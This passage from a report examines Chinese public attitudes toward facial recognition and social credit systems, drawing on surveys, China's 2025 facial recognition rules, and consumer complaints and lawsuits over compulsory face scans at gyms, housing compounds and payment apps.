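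Others may be resigned rather than content. Most of the people Kostka studied were convinced the intelligence services could access their data anyway. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance* describes later research in which Chinese participants valued their privacy highly but said they felt helpless to keep it. One said the information had leaked before facial recognition arrived. People who think their privacy is already lost have little reason to oppose a system that also offers discounts.

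In a survey of 6,100 Chinese people cited in *Between security and convenience*, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of traditional identification instead of facial recognition. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) notes that Western commentators often assume Chinese people care less about privacy. The low concern among East Asian Claude users can't support that assumption, since it doesn't measure Chinese opinion.

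People can also approve of social credit systems and still censor themselves. Almost one in five of Kostka's respondents had changed what they posted online to protect their social credit score, and 17% had ended online friendships because of the systems. These are self-reports, but respondents had little reason to invent them.

### Complaints about private and local uses

Most of these surveys date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers study Chinese opinion much less than American opinion. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 8.4% were about China and 28.3% were about the United States. More recent evidence comes from consumers' complaints and the government's attempts to deal with them.

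China's national rules on facial recognition took effect on June 1, 2025. *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released* (Wang, 2025) reports that an official at the internet regulator said the technology had drawn significant public attention. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), organisations can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. They can't pressure people into accepting a scan, and where they rely on consent, they have to obtain it separately and let people withdraw it. Anyone can report a violation.

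Many businesses have continued to require face scans regardless. In September 2026, *无人值守不刷脸难入场？* (Yin, 2026), a report in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, described two gym chains whose members had trouble getting in without a face scan when no staff were on duty. Other chains used QR codes or passcodes. The investigation began with a member who asked why she had to scan her face just to exercise. *调查｜景区年卡强制“刷脸”入园，游客人脸数据流向何方？* (Ye, 2026) investigated tourist sites that required face scans from annual pass holders.

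Payment apps have caused complaints on a larger scale. Beijing Youth Daily's *开通容易关闭难 平台为何强推“刷脸支付”？* (2026) found more than 14,800 complaints involving face payment on one consumer website. Customers said a pop-up had led them to switch it on by accident, and they then struggled to find the setting to turn it off. One person buying a ticket lost 704 yuan (about $100) in the two or three seconds the scan took. The payment company Alipay replied that users can turn the feature off in its settings, and denied having targets for switching people to it.

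These complainants chose to come forward, and they are few compared with the number of people who pay by phone in China. Many cared more about losing money than about who held an image of their face. But they show that people object when they lose control over a technology that most say they accept.

A Chongqing resident sued the company managing his housing compound because the only entrance required a face scan, even from people who showed an identity card. The company argued that residents had agreed to the system because it was announced in advance and nobody objected. The court rejected this argument and ordered the company to delete his data and give him another way in. Guo (2026) reports in *小区强制“刷脸”进门，业主将物业告上法庭！* that the case entered a national library of court cases on September 29, 2026. The residents' silence was poor evidence of consent, even though they can criticise a property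 manager far more safely than the police.

Local governments attract some criticism too. A June 2026 commentary in the business news outlet Yicai, *壹快评丨持身份证入住仍需刷脸？*, questioned whether local rules requiring face scans at short-term rentals have an adequate legal basis.

The targets of these complaints match the 2019 survey, in which Chinese respondents trusted private companies with facial recognition much less than they trusted the central government. They also match what Chinese media can safely print. A newspaper that investigates gyms may not be free to investigate a police camera network, so the lack of similar reports about the police isn't evidence that people approve of police surveillance. The 2025 rules allow cameras in public places where they are necessary for public security. The police ministry issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator and helps enforce them.
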